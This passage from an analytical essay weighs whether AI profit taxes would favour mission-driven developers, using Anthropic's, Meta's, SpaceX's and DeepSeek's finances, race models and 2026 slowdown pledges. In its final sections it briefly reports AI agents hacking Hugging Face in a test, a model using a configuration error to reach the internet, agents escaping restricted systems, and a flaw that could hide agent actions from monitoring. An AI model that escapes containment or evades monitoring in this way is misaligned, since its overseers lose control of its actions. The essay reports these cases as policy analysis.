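| Operating loss | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Net loss | 80.7 | 23.3 |
| Cash and short-term investments at the end | 131.7 | 131.8 |

*Billions of dollars. The first-half operating loss and the cash figure for June come from Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, and the third-quarter figures from The Tech Portal.*

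The operating loss is a better guide to the business because it excludes the revaluation. Anthropic nearly covered its running costs, and it made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Mowshowitz puts its cash flow for the first half at positive $3.9 billion.

That figure cannot include money from investors. Anthropic's cash and short-term investments rose from $20.3 billion at the end of 2025 to $131.7 billion six months later, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. The business therefore supplied less than 4 percent of the increase. Nearly all the rest must have come from investors, who had put in $141.1 billion over the company's lifetime.

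A company can make an operating loss and still take in more cash than it pays out. When it pays employees partly in shares, it records a cost without spending cash. It may also receive customers' payments before it can count them as revenue, and record expenses before it pays its suppliers. Anthropic's operating result and its cash flow differed by about $4.6 billion in the first half, and items of this kind must account for the difference.

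A profit tax applies to income minus deductible costs, not to cash holdings like these, so a company with an operating loss usually owes little or nothing. Revaluing the notes generally doesn't change the tax bill. American law also lets companies carry losses forward and set them against up to 80 percent of taxable income in later years. Anthropic's operating loss in 2025 alone was more than $8 billion, so a 50 percent profit tax would collect very little from it at first.

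### What Anthropic has promised to spend

Estimates of Anthropic's spending commitments differ because they count different things. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure. Kahawatungu added up the contracts with seven named suppliers and got about $637 billion, while Mowshowitz estimated the total at roughly $800 billion. The most recent figure, from the accounts Anthropic added on November 2, is $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, according to The Tech Portal. Nearly all of this is for computing and infrastructure, and $69.8 billion is due within 12 months. For comparison, Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue was about $68 billion.

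These contracts last for years. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* lists at least $110 billion for Amazon by April 2036 and up to $120.5 billion for SpaceXAI by 2029. The SpaceXAI contract will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, which Anthropic expects in December 2026.

Anthropic could not easily cut this spending if a tax reduced its profits. 24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата* cites a Reuters report that about 80 percent of $518 billion of the commitments was under contracts that Anthropic could not cancel, or had to pay whether or not it used the capacity. Its income is much less certain. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains that customers pay largely according to use, so slower growth could leave Anthropic short of cash. A tax passed now would therefore have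 little effect on much of the planned spending, whatever the controllers' motives.

### A 50 percent tax on future profits

The cash Anthropic held in September and the money it raised in November come to about $237 billion. This excludes fees and about $2 billion for existing shareholders, who planned to sell 23.6 million of their own shares. Beyond the $237 billion, Anthropic would need to find about $660 billion to meet its commitments. How much of that remainder a tax would put at risk depends on future sales, so the following calculation is only an illustration.

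Suppose the $660 billion falls due over ten years. Anthropic covers $500 billion with the customer revenue left after its other costs, and raises the remaining $160 billion from new investors. Suppose also that the company is worth $1.5 trillion before the new investment and $1.66 trillion after it, and that the tax takes half of everything investors would otherwise receive. The calculation ignores interest and the tax benefit of past losses.

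New investors would pay $160 billion only for a stake worth that much, which is about 10 percent of the company without a tax. The tax halves the company's value to $830 billion, so they would need 19 percent for the same investment. They would refuse to buy at the old share price because they would earn half as much. If the price fell far enough, they could earn as much as before, and the existing shareholders would bear the loss.

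Whether the tax also takes money intended for the commitments depends on its design. Under an ordinary profit tax, Anthropic could deduct payments for computing as a business cost. These payments would exceed the $500 billion from customers, so the company would owe no tax over the ten years, assuming it can set losses in one year against profits in another. A tax with no such deduction, like the prize tax in the worked example, would take $250 billion. Investors would then have to supply $410 billion instead of $160 billion, in return for almost half of the company.

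The lower part of the table shows a much less successful Anthropic, worth $500 billion before the new investment, whose customers supply only $300 billion.

| | Tax | From customers | From investors | Company's value with the new money | New investors' stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of $1.5 trillion | None | 500 | 160 | 1,660 | 10% |
| | 50%, computing deductible | 500 | 160 | 830 | 19% |
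| | 50%, computing not deductible | 250 | 410 | 830 | 49% |
| Value of $500 billion | None | 300 | 360 | 860 | 42% |
| | 50%, computing deductible | 300 | 360 | 430 | 84% |
| | 50%, computing not deductible | 150 | 510 | 430 | Not possible |

*Billions of dollars, except for the stakes. Author's calculation on the assumptions in the text.*

In the last row, the investors would have to put in more than the whole company would be worth, which is the break-even limit from the worked example. If computing is deductible, Anthropic would reach this limit at a tax rate of about 90 percent in the successful case and 58 percent in the less successful one. If computing is not deductible, it would reach the limit at about 69 and 43 percent. At the price investors paid in November, a 50 percent tax would not stop Anthropic from raising the money, but it would leave less room for disappointing sales.

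The estimate of $500 billion from customers may be too low. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about half of its revenue on costs other than computing. At that ratio, it would need average revenue of about $100 billion a year to provide the $500 billion. CNA's *Anthropic's path from AI startup to industry-defining IPO* cites a Reuters report that Anthropic expected revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028. If revenue reached that level and stayed there, customers could pay for all the existing commitments, and Anthropic would need investors only for further expansion. That expansion seems likely, since Mowshowitz believes Anthropic will need more computing power than it has ordered so far.

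### How much the founders would give up

The founders' shares give them a strong financial reason to care about the tax. Each holds between 241 and 245 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the offering price, and their combined holdings are worth about $141 billion. In the successful case, with computing costs deductible, the tax and the sale of new shares would reduce this total to about $63 billion. Even founders who cared only about money would keep going for a stake that large, so their decision to stay would not show that they were ideologically driven.

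According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, the founders have pledged to give 80 percent of their equity to charity. This weakens their personal motive to get rich, but founders who want to fund good causes still gain from higher profits, and a tax would reduce what they could give away. The pledge is therefore evidence of how they want to use the money, but weaker evidence that a tax would have little effect on their decisions.

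According to The Straits Times, Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that its structure could lead to choices that hurt its financial results, even in the long run, and that it might delay or abandon business opportunities for the sake of its mission. It lists AI-specific taxes among the risks to its business. Companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and Anthropic's risk section runs to more than 90 pages, so these statements don't show how much money the controllers would sacrifice. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down its willingness to pay for safety to seem like a normal company.

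Anthropic's dispute with the American military is better evidence. In February 2026, President Trump said he was ordering the government to stop working with Anthropic, which had refused to drop its restrictions on military use of its models. Anthropic went to court to fight being put on a national security blacklist. So the people who control the company were willing to risk some revenue for a principle. Investors continued to back them, and CNA notes that Anthropic raised $65 billion in May at a valuation of $965 billion, up from $380 billion in February. But those investors expected an excellent return despite the dispute, and a tax that halved that return would test their support much more.

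Like Microsoft at OpenAI, some investors may have reasons to fund Anthropic besides the return on their shares. Four of the six companies in the private placement, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and TSMC, make or design chips, and Alphabet and Microsoft sell computing power. If Anthropic survives, it will keep buying from companies like these, so they might support it at a return that a pension fund would refuse. Alphabet's Google expects up to $114.5 billion from Anthropic through 2033. A tax on AI developers alone would not directly reduce the suppliers' profits on sales to Anthropic.

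### How long the money already raised would last

The worked example assumed that investors could withhold their money before each round of spending, but Anthropic's investors have already provided enough to cover several years. If they refused to buy more shares, revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, and computing remained about half of costs, Anthropic would have roughly $35 billion a year from customers to pay for computing. The commitments due in the next 12 months are about $70 billion, and the rest would average about $92 billion a year over the following nine years. On these assumptions, the $237 billion would run out in four to five years.

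Anthropic would probably run into trouble sooner, because a lower share price would force it to pay employees more in cash, and lenders might demand repayment once they expected it to run short of cash. Growing sales would delay this. A profit-seeking company with the same cash and contracts could also last for years, but its shareholders might replace the management or force a sale in the meantime. Anthropic's founders and the trust could prevent its shareholders from doing either.

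Conviction affects how the people who control Anthropic use the money it already has, and how large a stake they would sell to raise more, but it cannot replace investors. The first funding round, in 2021, raised $124 million, which a few wealthy sympathizers could have provided. By May 2026, a single round was more than 500 times as large. If investors stopped buying, the founders could not make up the difference from their own fortunes either, because these consist largely of Anthropic shares. Whatever drove investors away would also lower the price of those shares.

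## Meta, xAI and DeepSeek: developers with an owner's money behind them

An owner with both voting control and another source of money could keep a developer running after its investors left. Anthropic's founders have only voting control, so the claim about profit taxes should be stronger for developers whose owners have both. Three developers appear to have such an owner. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta, which earns its money from advertising. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company that took over xAI, the maker of the Grok models, in February 2026. Liang Wenfeng controls DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that began inside his hedge fund. How independent these developers are depends on how much they spend on AI each year, how much money their owners can direct, and how long that money would last if AI earned nothing.

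### Meta's advertising money

Zuckerberg owns less than a fifth of Meta, but most of his shares carry ten votes each, which gives him a majority of the votes. He can therefore replace directors who disagree with him.

It will soon be easier for Meta to raise money without weakening Zuckerberg's control. Meta (2026) announced in October that it would create a class of non-voting shares, partly to pay for growth in AI and partly to keep him in charge. In 2027, each shareholder will receive one of these shares for every share they already hold. Meta can then sell more of them without reducing his voting power, and he can sell his own without losing votes, although he has signed an agreement with the company that covers such sales.

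So far, Meta has hardly needed outside money. EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026) reports that advertising brought in $63.1 billion of its $64.6 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) puts the cash generated by its operations at $32.8 billion and its capital spending at $34.9 billion, nearly double that of a year earlier. Meta expects capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion for the whole of 2026. That spending also pays for the computing behind its advertising and social networks, so it overstates what Meta spends on developing frontier models.

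If Meta's new AI products never earned anything and every quarter matched the third, Meta would fall about $14 billion short each year after paying dividends. The $82.5 billion it held in cash and securities would cover that shortfall for about six years. A legal settlement over teenagers' mental health, which could cost up to $18.6 billion, might shorten that period to less than five years.

The estimate is sensitive to both income and spending. Meta credits AI with improving its advertising recommendations, and if advertising revenue were 10 percent lower without AI, the money would last about two years. If capital spending rose to $200 billion a year with no increase in income, it would last only about 13 months. Meta hasn't set a budget for 2027, but it expects to keep investing aggressively.

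In September 2025, Zuckerberg said on a podcast that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he saw more risk in being too slow. That view could come from an ideologically driven owner or from a profit-seeker who expected an enormous payoff.

Zuckerberg's record at Reality Labs, Meta's virtual reality division, is better evidence of the losses he will tolerate. The division has lost money for years, and Meta expects it to lose another $18 billion to $19 billion in 2026. Meta plans to cut the loss to about $15 billion in 2027, mainly to free money for AI. An owner with Zuckerberg's votes and Meta's advertising income can evidently support an unprofitable project for a long time, though his priorities can change.

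### SpaceX and the companies that rent from it

Musk's control of SpaceX is even firmer. Before the company listed its shares in June, SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) put his share of the votes after the sale at about 82.4 percent. The share counts in the filing imply that he would own about 46 percent of the company, including shares he keeps only if he meets certain targets. SpaceX could issue new one-vote shares equal to three times its total share count, and Musk would still have a majority of the votes.

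CII (2026), an association of institutional investors, warned that buyers of the new shares would have little or no say in how SpaceX was run. To sue directors on the company's behalf, shareholders need at least 3 percent of the shares, worth $45 billion or more at the expected valuation (Fortune, 2026).

SpaceX's stated mission is to make life multiplanetary, understand the universe and spread consciousness to the stars. The company says that AI can speed this up and that the mission is the foundation of its business plan. It also estimates that AI accounts for $26.5 trillion of the $28.5 trillion market it hopes to serve. One of Musk's share awards combines the commercial motive with the mission, because it pays out only if SpaceX both reaches certain market values and meets a target for a human colony.

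Musk's other businesses fund less of the AI effort than one might expect. Sriram (2026), in *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*, describes the satellite internet service Starlink and related operations as SpaceX's main financial engine. We can roughly check how much they contribute using the prospectus figures for 2025.

| Part of SpaceX, 2025 | Earnings before depreciation | Capital spending | Left over |
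|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite internet | 7.2 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Rockets | 0.7 | 3.8 | −3.2 |
| AI | −1.2 | 12.7 | −14.0 |

*Billions of dollars. The earnings are SpaceX's "adjusted" figures, which also leave out some other costs. Totals may not add up because of rounding.*

The rocket business spent everything the satellite business had left over, so together they contributed nothing to AI. SpaceX must have covered most of the $14 billion from lenders, investors or cash it already had. Musk could have delayed new rockets to pay for AI, but he would have given up part of one mission for another.

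The share sale provided much more. SpaceX expected to receive $74.4 billion after fees, or $85.7 billion if the banks used their option to buy extra shares. But by the third quarter, its AI business was spending $16.4 billion on capital investment every three months. At that pace, the proceeds would last 12 to 14 months if the AI business earned nothing and its running costs stayed at their early 2026 level.

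The proceeds could run out sooner. Sriram reports that SpaceX expects capital spending to stay near the third quarter's total of $19.6 billion in the near future, but Fakti.bg's *SpaceX beats expectations with $14.6 billion in revenue* (2026) reports that the finance chief expects $35 billion to $40 billion in the fourth quarter. At the higher rate, the proceeds would last little more than half a year.

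SpaceX could fund Grok for longer if it stopped building data centers. It had 1.7 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of September. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) puts the satellite business's quarterly operating profit at $2.4 billion, or about $9.5 billion a year. That might cover the cost of training models on existing machines. But Grok already trails the leading models and would probably fall further behind without new data centers.

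SpaceX's AI business earned $7.6 billion in the third quarter, mostly from renting out computing power. Its customers include Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI, which develop their own models. Under agreements signed in May 2026, Anthropic alone pays $1.25 billion a month, according to SpaceX's prospectus. That is $15 billion a year, or about 23 percent of SpaceX's AI investment at the third-quarter pace. According to Anthropic's October filing, the payment for the full capacity is $3.1 billion a month, which would equal more than half of that investment.

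A tax that drove SpaceX's rivals out of the race would therefore take away some of its best customers. EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) reports a related concern from the analyst Craig Moffett, who argues that the construction program needs customers outside the technology industry. In the worked example, the ideologically driven developers gained when weaker rivals left, but SpaceX might lose more in rent than it gained from a better chance of winning, although it could use the empty data centers for Grok.

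### DeepSeek's change of funding

Liang founded DeepSeek in 2023 as an offshoot of the AI research unit at High-Flyer, the hedge fund he had started with two classmates. It took no outside investment until 2026, and Liang still owned nearly 90 percent. In those first years, it came the closest of the three to running on its owner's money.

That changed in June. Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise* reports that Liang made the largest contribution, around $3 billion, and that some investors pushed DeepSeek to find more ways to charge users. According to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026), Liang told investors before the round that basic research and artificial general intelligence came ahead of short-term profit.

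The terms gave Liang unusual protection from investor pressure, even if returns disappoint. Most investors had to put their money into a partnership he manages, with no votes, and agree not to sell for five years. The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round* notes one exception, a state-backed AI fund that invested directly and kept its votes, and adds that Reuters could not verify the details.

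A second round in October raised about $15 billion. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs* reports that DeepSeek increased its target at least twice, from 50 billion yuan to 80 billion and then to about 100 billion. Liang's stake fell from 81.65 percent in June to 67.4 percent, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026). At the reported valuation of $86 billion, his stake would have fallen by almost exactly this much if he had bought none of the new shares. He appears to have supplied about 40 percent of the first round and little or none of the second.

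His fortune of $55 billion doesn't make him independent of investors either. If DeepSeek is worth $86 billion, his 67.4 percent stake is worth about $58 billion, so nearly all his wealth must be in the company. Like Anthropic's founders, he could not count on that wealth if investors lost confidence.

DeepSeek doesn't have to publish what it spends. The two rounds brought in about $22.4 billion, which would last four and a half years at $5 billion a year, or slightly more than two at $10 billion. Meta spends the full $22.4 billion in about two months, but DeepSeek has built competitive models for far less than its American rivals. DeepSeek's sales would help a little. Mint's *Chinese AI startup DeekSeek raises $15 billion ahead of potential IPO* reports that Liang put them at an annualized $1 billion in September.

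### How independent the owners are

| | Meta | SpaceX (xAI) | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Zuckerberg | Musk | Liang |
| Control | Majority of votes | 82.4% of votes | 67.4% of shares, and manages most first-round investors' money |
| Yearly AI spending | 135–145, including other computing | About 66 in capital spending | Not public |
| Yearly cash from other business | About 131 | About 0 after its own investment | Not public |
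| Other money | 82.5 in cash and securities | 74.4 expected from the share sale | 22.4 raised in 2026 |
| Time at this pace if AI earned nothing | About 6 years | About 1 year | 2 to 4.5 years, if spending is 5–10 a year |

*Billions of dollars. Author's calculations from the figures in the text. Meta's yearly cash and SpaceX's yearly AI spending are four times their third-quarter figures. SpaceX's cash from other business is for 2025.*

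Only Meta comes close to paying for its AI spending from another business. The owners of xAI and DeepSeek have secure control but rely on money from investors who expect a return. Both companies already have most of that money, so it would soften the effect of a new tax for a while, as it would at Anthropic.

Control also lets the owners spend other shareholders' money. If SpaceX spends a dollar on a goal that brings no profit, Musk bears about 46 cents and other shareholders bear the rest. Liang would bear about 67 cents at DeepSeek, and Zuckerberg less than 20 cents at Meta. By contrast, the sole owner of a baseball club who gives up profit to win bears the full cost.

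The price of shares limits this freedom. Investors should pay less for new shares if they expect the owner to put other goals ahead of profit, so the owner bears some of the cost of pursuing those goals. Meta is again the exception, because its shareholders invested long ago and it can spend its advertising profits without asking them for more money.

### Profit as another reason to stay

All three owners may also expect to become much richer. Fakti.bg reports that SpaceX expects annual recurring revenue of $500 billion to $1 trillion by the end of 2027, at least eight times its annualized revenue in the third quarter. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, credits AI with substantial extra advertising income, according to ABC Color's *Meta gana 52.481 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026). DeepSeek is preparing to list its shares in Shanghai in early 2027.

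DeepSeek's prices are equally hard to interpret. The Decoder reports that DeepSeek made a 75 percent discount on one of its models permanent, so that output cost about a thirty-fifth of what OpenAI charged for GPT-5.5. This could reflect a belief that AI should be cheap and open, or a plan to win customers and charge them later. Either way, low prices reduce what rivals can expect to earn. Shares in two Chinese competitors, MiniMax and Z.AI, fell when DeepSeek released another inexpensive model in September. A developer that doesn't insist on profit can therefore discourage profit-seeking rivals even without a tax on AI profits.

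A tax would separate the motives only if it made staying unprofitable, which a tax confined to AI profits might not do. Such a tax would leave Meta's advertising income alone, and the company could keep subsidizing its models. (One bill before Congress would forbid this kind of subsidy.)

A broad profit tax would be more serious for Meta. Excluding the legal charge, its third-quarter operating profit was $22.9 billion, or about $92 billion a year, and its tax rate was 17 percent. Raising the rate to 50 percent would cost Meta about $30 billion a year, increasing its annual shortfall from $14 billion to $44 billion. Its cash would then last slightly less than two years instead of six.

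This assumes that the tax applies to accounting profit, from which Meta deducts the cost of a data center gradually. If Meta could deduct all its capital spending at once, $140 billion of deductions would cancel most of its taxable income, and it would owe very little tax, however high the rate. It would owe much only if it spent less, so a high rate with immediate deductions would encourage Zuckerberg to put advertising profits into AI instead of paying them out.

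### Investors' influence on the owners

Zuckerberg has given way to investors before. In October 2022, after Meta's share price had fallen about two-thirds from its peak, the investment firm Altimeter published an open letter asking him to cut staff, capital spending and investment in virtual reality. Within weeks, Meta said it would lay off 11,000 employees. Its capital spending fell from about $32 billion in 2022 to $28 billion in 2023.

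The episode is weak evidence of a cut in AI spending. Meta attributed part of the reduction to a new data center design better suited to AI, and it kept investing in AI. Reality Labs' losses rose from $13.7 billion to $16.1 billion in the same period, so Zuckerberg accepted cuts elsewhere but not in the project he was known for. If AI is now that project, he might protect it too. But Meta could easily absorb those losses in 2023, whereas its AI spending now exceeds the cash its operations generate.

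Since then, investors have mostly encouraged spending. Meta's shares rose almost 6 percent in late trading after the October results, even though its free cash flow had turned negative. SpaceX's shares also rose. These reactions don't show what the owners would do if investors objected.

Lenders may become more important than shareholders at SpaceX. Gerut cites analysts' forecasts that the company's capital spending will rise from about $70 billion in 2026 to $197 billion in 2028, and its debt from $50.7 billion in 2025 to $350 billion in 2029. At 6 percent interest, the 2029 debt would cost $21 billion a year, more than twice the satellite business's current operating profit. Lenders gain nothing from Musk's mission and, unlike shareholders, aren't paid more if SpaceX wins the race, so they have a strong reason to refuse new loans when its prospects worsen.

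Musk could not quickly replace them from his own fortune. He cannot sell any of his SpaceX shares until 2027, and a large sale after that would lower the price of the rest. The stock market has already weakened. On November 20 the S&P 500 index of American shares entered a correction, usually defined as a fall of at least 10 percent from a recent high.

### Selection by location

DeepSeek's owner, headquarters and main investors are in China, so an American profit tax would fall on its rivals and mostly miss it. In the worked example, suppose that one of the two ideologically driven developers is abroad and that a 50 percent prize tax applies only to the other three developers. Winning is then worth 150 to the foreign developer, 100 to the American ideologically driven developer, and 50 to each profit-seeker. The profit-seekers leave the race, as before. The foreign developer still spends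 36, while the American one spends 24. The foreign developer's chance of winning rises from 40 to 60 percent.

The same tax would also help a foreign developer that cared only about money. If one of the profit-seekers were abroad, winning would still be worth 100 to it, the same as to each of the two ideologically driven American developers after tax. Its chance of winning would rise from 10 to 33 percent, and the American profit-seeker would leave the race.

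DeepSeek could be less sensitive to returns than its American rivals, even if China introduced a similar tax, because its backers have aims besides profit. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reports that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions joined the October round. Beijing wants to reduce its dependence on foreign technology, and DeepSeek has helped Chinese chipmakers run advanced models on their products. However, the state fund's stake in the first round was only about $150 million, although it had earlier considered leading the round.

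A US tax on what foreign developers earn from American customers would have little effect on DeepSeek, because American companies can download its models and run them on their own computers without paying DeepSeek.

A tax on computing power might reach further if the government collected it from the companies that sell the chips. DeepSeek still uses Nvidia's chips for its most complex training, so a tax on those sales would raise its costs along with everyone else's, although American export controls already restrict what it can buy. But DeepSeek is moving more of its training to Chinese hardware in partnership with Huawei, and a higher price for Nvidia's chips would give it another reason to switch.

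## Which developers offered to slow down in 2026

The fourth step of the claim is that the developers left after a profit tax race harder or respond less to money. The danger would also depend on how many precautions they take, because a developer can get ahead by taking fewer as well as by spending more. In 2026, several frontier developers paused training, delayed a model or called for a general slowdown. If conviction makes developers reckless, the most ideologically driven ones should have been the least willing to take such steps.

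### Fewer teams, more enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the choice between speed and safety. Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI, which works with a probability equal to that team's s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind which team succeeds, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

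Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e to it. The cost is an extra risk of disaster, ε, in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance when

s = µ/(en)

or, if that is more than 1, the teams take full precautions. The risk therefore depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams. If µ is 1, four teams with an enmity of 0.5 face a 50 percent risk of disaster. If two of them leave and nothing else changes, the risk falls to zero. If the two that remain have an enmity of 1, it is 50 percent again.

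| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 0.5 | 50% | 68% | 61% |
| Two | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two | 0.75 | 33% | 62% | 56% |
| Two | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

*Risk of disaster when µ is 1. Author's calculation from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.*

A tax that halved the number of developers would therefore make the race safer unless the remaining ones were much more hostile to each other. AI developers know much about their rivals' capabilities from published test results, so the last column is probably the most realistic. In that column, two teams with the maximum enmity are slightly more dangerous than four moderately hostile ones.

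Money is also part of what a team loses when a rival wins, so a profit tax would lower enmity among the developers that stay. Enmity is probably higher among developers that want power than among those with a mission such as safety.

### When a lead leaves room for safety

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who each buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Their odds of winning follow Tullock's rule, applied to performance instead of spending, and a disaster hurts everyone. The results come from solving the model by computer for many sets of values, so they are patterns rather than proofs.

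If one developer gets computing power cheaply enough and its rivals don't, the risk of disaster falls toward zero, because the rivals can hardly compete and the leader can concentrate on safety. A small advantage can raise the risk instead. Helping the developer that fears disaster more can also raise it, because its rival takes less care over safety to keep up, and the cautious developer may be unable to make up for that.

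These results assume that a developer values performance only as a way to win. Jensen and colleagues note that the benefit of a large lead is less certain if a developer also wants advanced AI to arrive sooner for its own sake. Such a developer might keep hurrying after its last rival had left. The model also has a fixed set of developers, so it can't show what happens when a tax drives some out.

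However, it qualifies the case for an effort tax, because a tax on computing power makes safety more expensive along with performance. Suppose performance and safety each grow with the square root of the computing power devoted to them. If a 1 percent gain in performance makes a system 1.5 percent less safe, halving both kinds of spending improves a developer's odds of avoiding disaster by about 19 percent. If the same gain makes the system only 0.5 percent less safe, halving both worsens the odds by about 16 percent. An effort tax would slow the race in both cases but make the outcome safer only in the first.

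### Anthropic's promises

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy on catastrophic risks and dropped a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This is what the claim about ideologically driven developers predicts, since a company founded to promote safety had decided that stopping alone would not serve its mission.

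Opinion within the industry then shifted. In July, a staff letter called for preparations for a possible slowdown. That month, OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that the details of the attack left many people far more alarmed.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) gave that attack as one of two reasons for wanting to slow down. The other was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He thought a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that even an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

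He proposed three steps. Developers would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, and it would not have to slow down unless others did.

Anthropic's prospectus for its share sale took the same position a month later. Mowshowitz interprets it to mean that Anthropic will accept evaluators but will not limit the pace of development on its own. He adds that Anthropic's business plan depends on using AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Using AI to build better AI is the main danger Amodei had warned about in September.

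On November 30, Anthropic went further than its prospectus had suggested. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, it postponed pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also said it had reassigned more than 100 employees from improving capabilities to alignment and security. Anthropic must now wait 14 days before using newly trained models to help with research on more capable ones. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it can better detect misuse.

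Amodei called the delay "very substantial", because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, a six-week delay would use up half of it. But six weeks is less than an eighth of the year or two he had hoped to gain. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller research projects are continuing, which makes up for some of the lost time. The delay came less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, when new investors had already paid for their shares.

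Anthropic has partly kept its promise about evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, though it can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public. CNA also cites a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had at first sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concludes that neither company is giving the full access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

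### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped more work in 2026 than Anthropic did, but mostly after something had gone wrong. In August, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI said it had paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks, Axios reported. In September, it paused training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported the same month that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

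OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had AI agents try to break out of its restricted systems, and some reached the internet through software flaws the company hadn't known about. OpenAI had said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It restarted training on October 1 after fixing the flaws and blocking internet access.

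OpenAI itself judged whether that condition had been met. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that, during an earlier review, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, had found several weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

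A few hours after Amodei's November essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed setting limits on how far AI may surpass people and letting society relax them as safety methods and human abilities improved. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future. OpenAI gave no date for slowing down. It said that the September pause had come at a "real competitive cost" and that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed similar standards.

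### Google, xAI and Meta

In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on the day of Amodei's first essay. Altman agreed and promised to match the pledge on evaluators. Musk, who controls xAI, posted "Dario is right". The fourth lab was presumably Google, where Demis Hassabis runs DeepMind, because Meta's Zuckerberg disagreed. According to ETV Bharat, Zuckerberg suggested three days later that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns.

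The endorsements had little visible effect at Google or xAI. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. Google may have trained them before September, so the releases don't prove that it ignored the call. xAI doesn't appear to have paused, and its parent company, SpaceX, planned to spend more on new capacity in the last quarter of 2026.

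| Developer | Position on a common slowdown | Steps of its own | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Proposed it | Evaluators, six-week delay, 14-day wait | METR at work with some limits, delay under way |
| OpenAI | Supported it | Evaluators, training pauses, one model shelved | Training resumed, evaluators' access incomplete |
| Google | Apparently supported it | No comparable pause reported | Four new models released |
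| xAI | Supported it | No comparable pause reported | Higher spending planned |
| Meta | Considered it unnecessary | Delay of one model | Heavy investment planned for 2027 |

### Whether restraint followed motive

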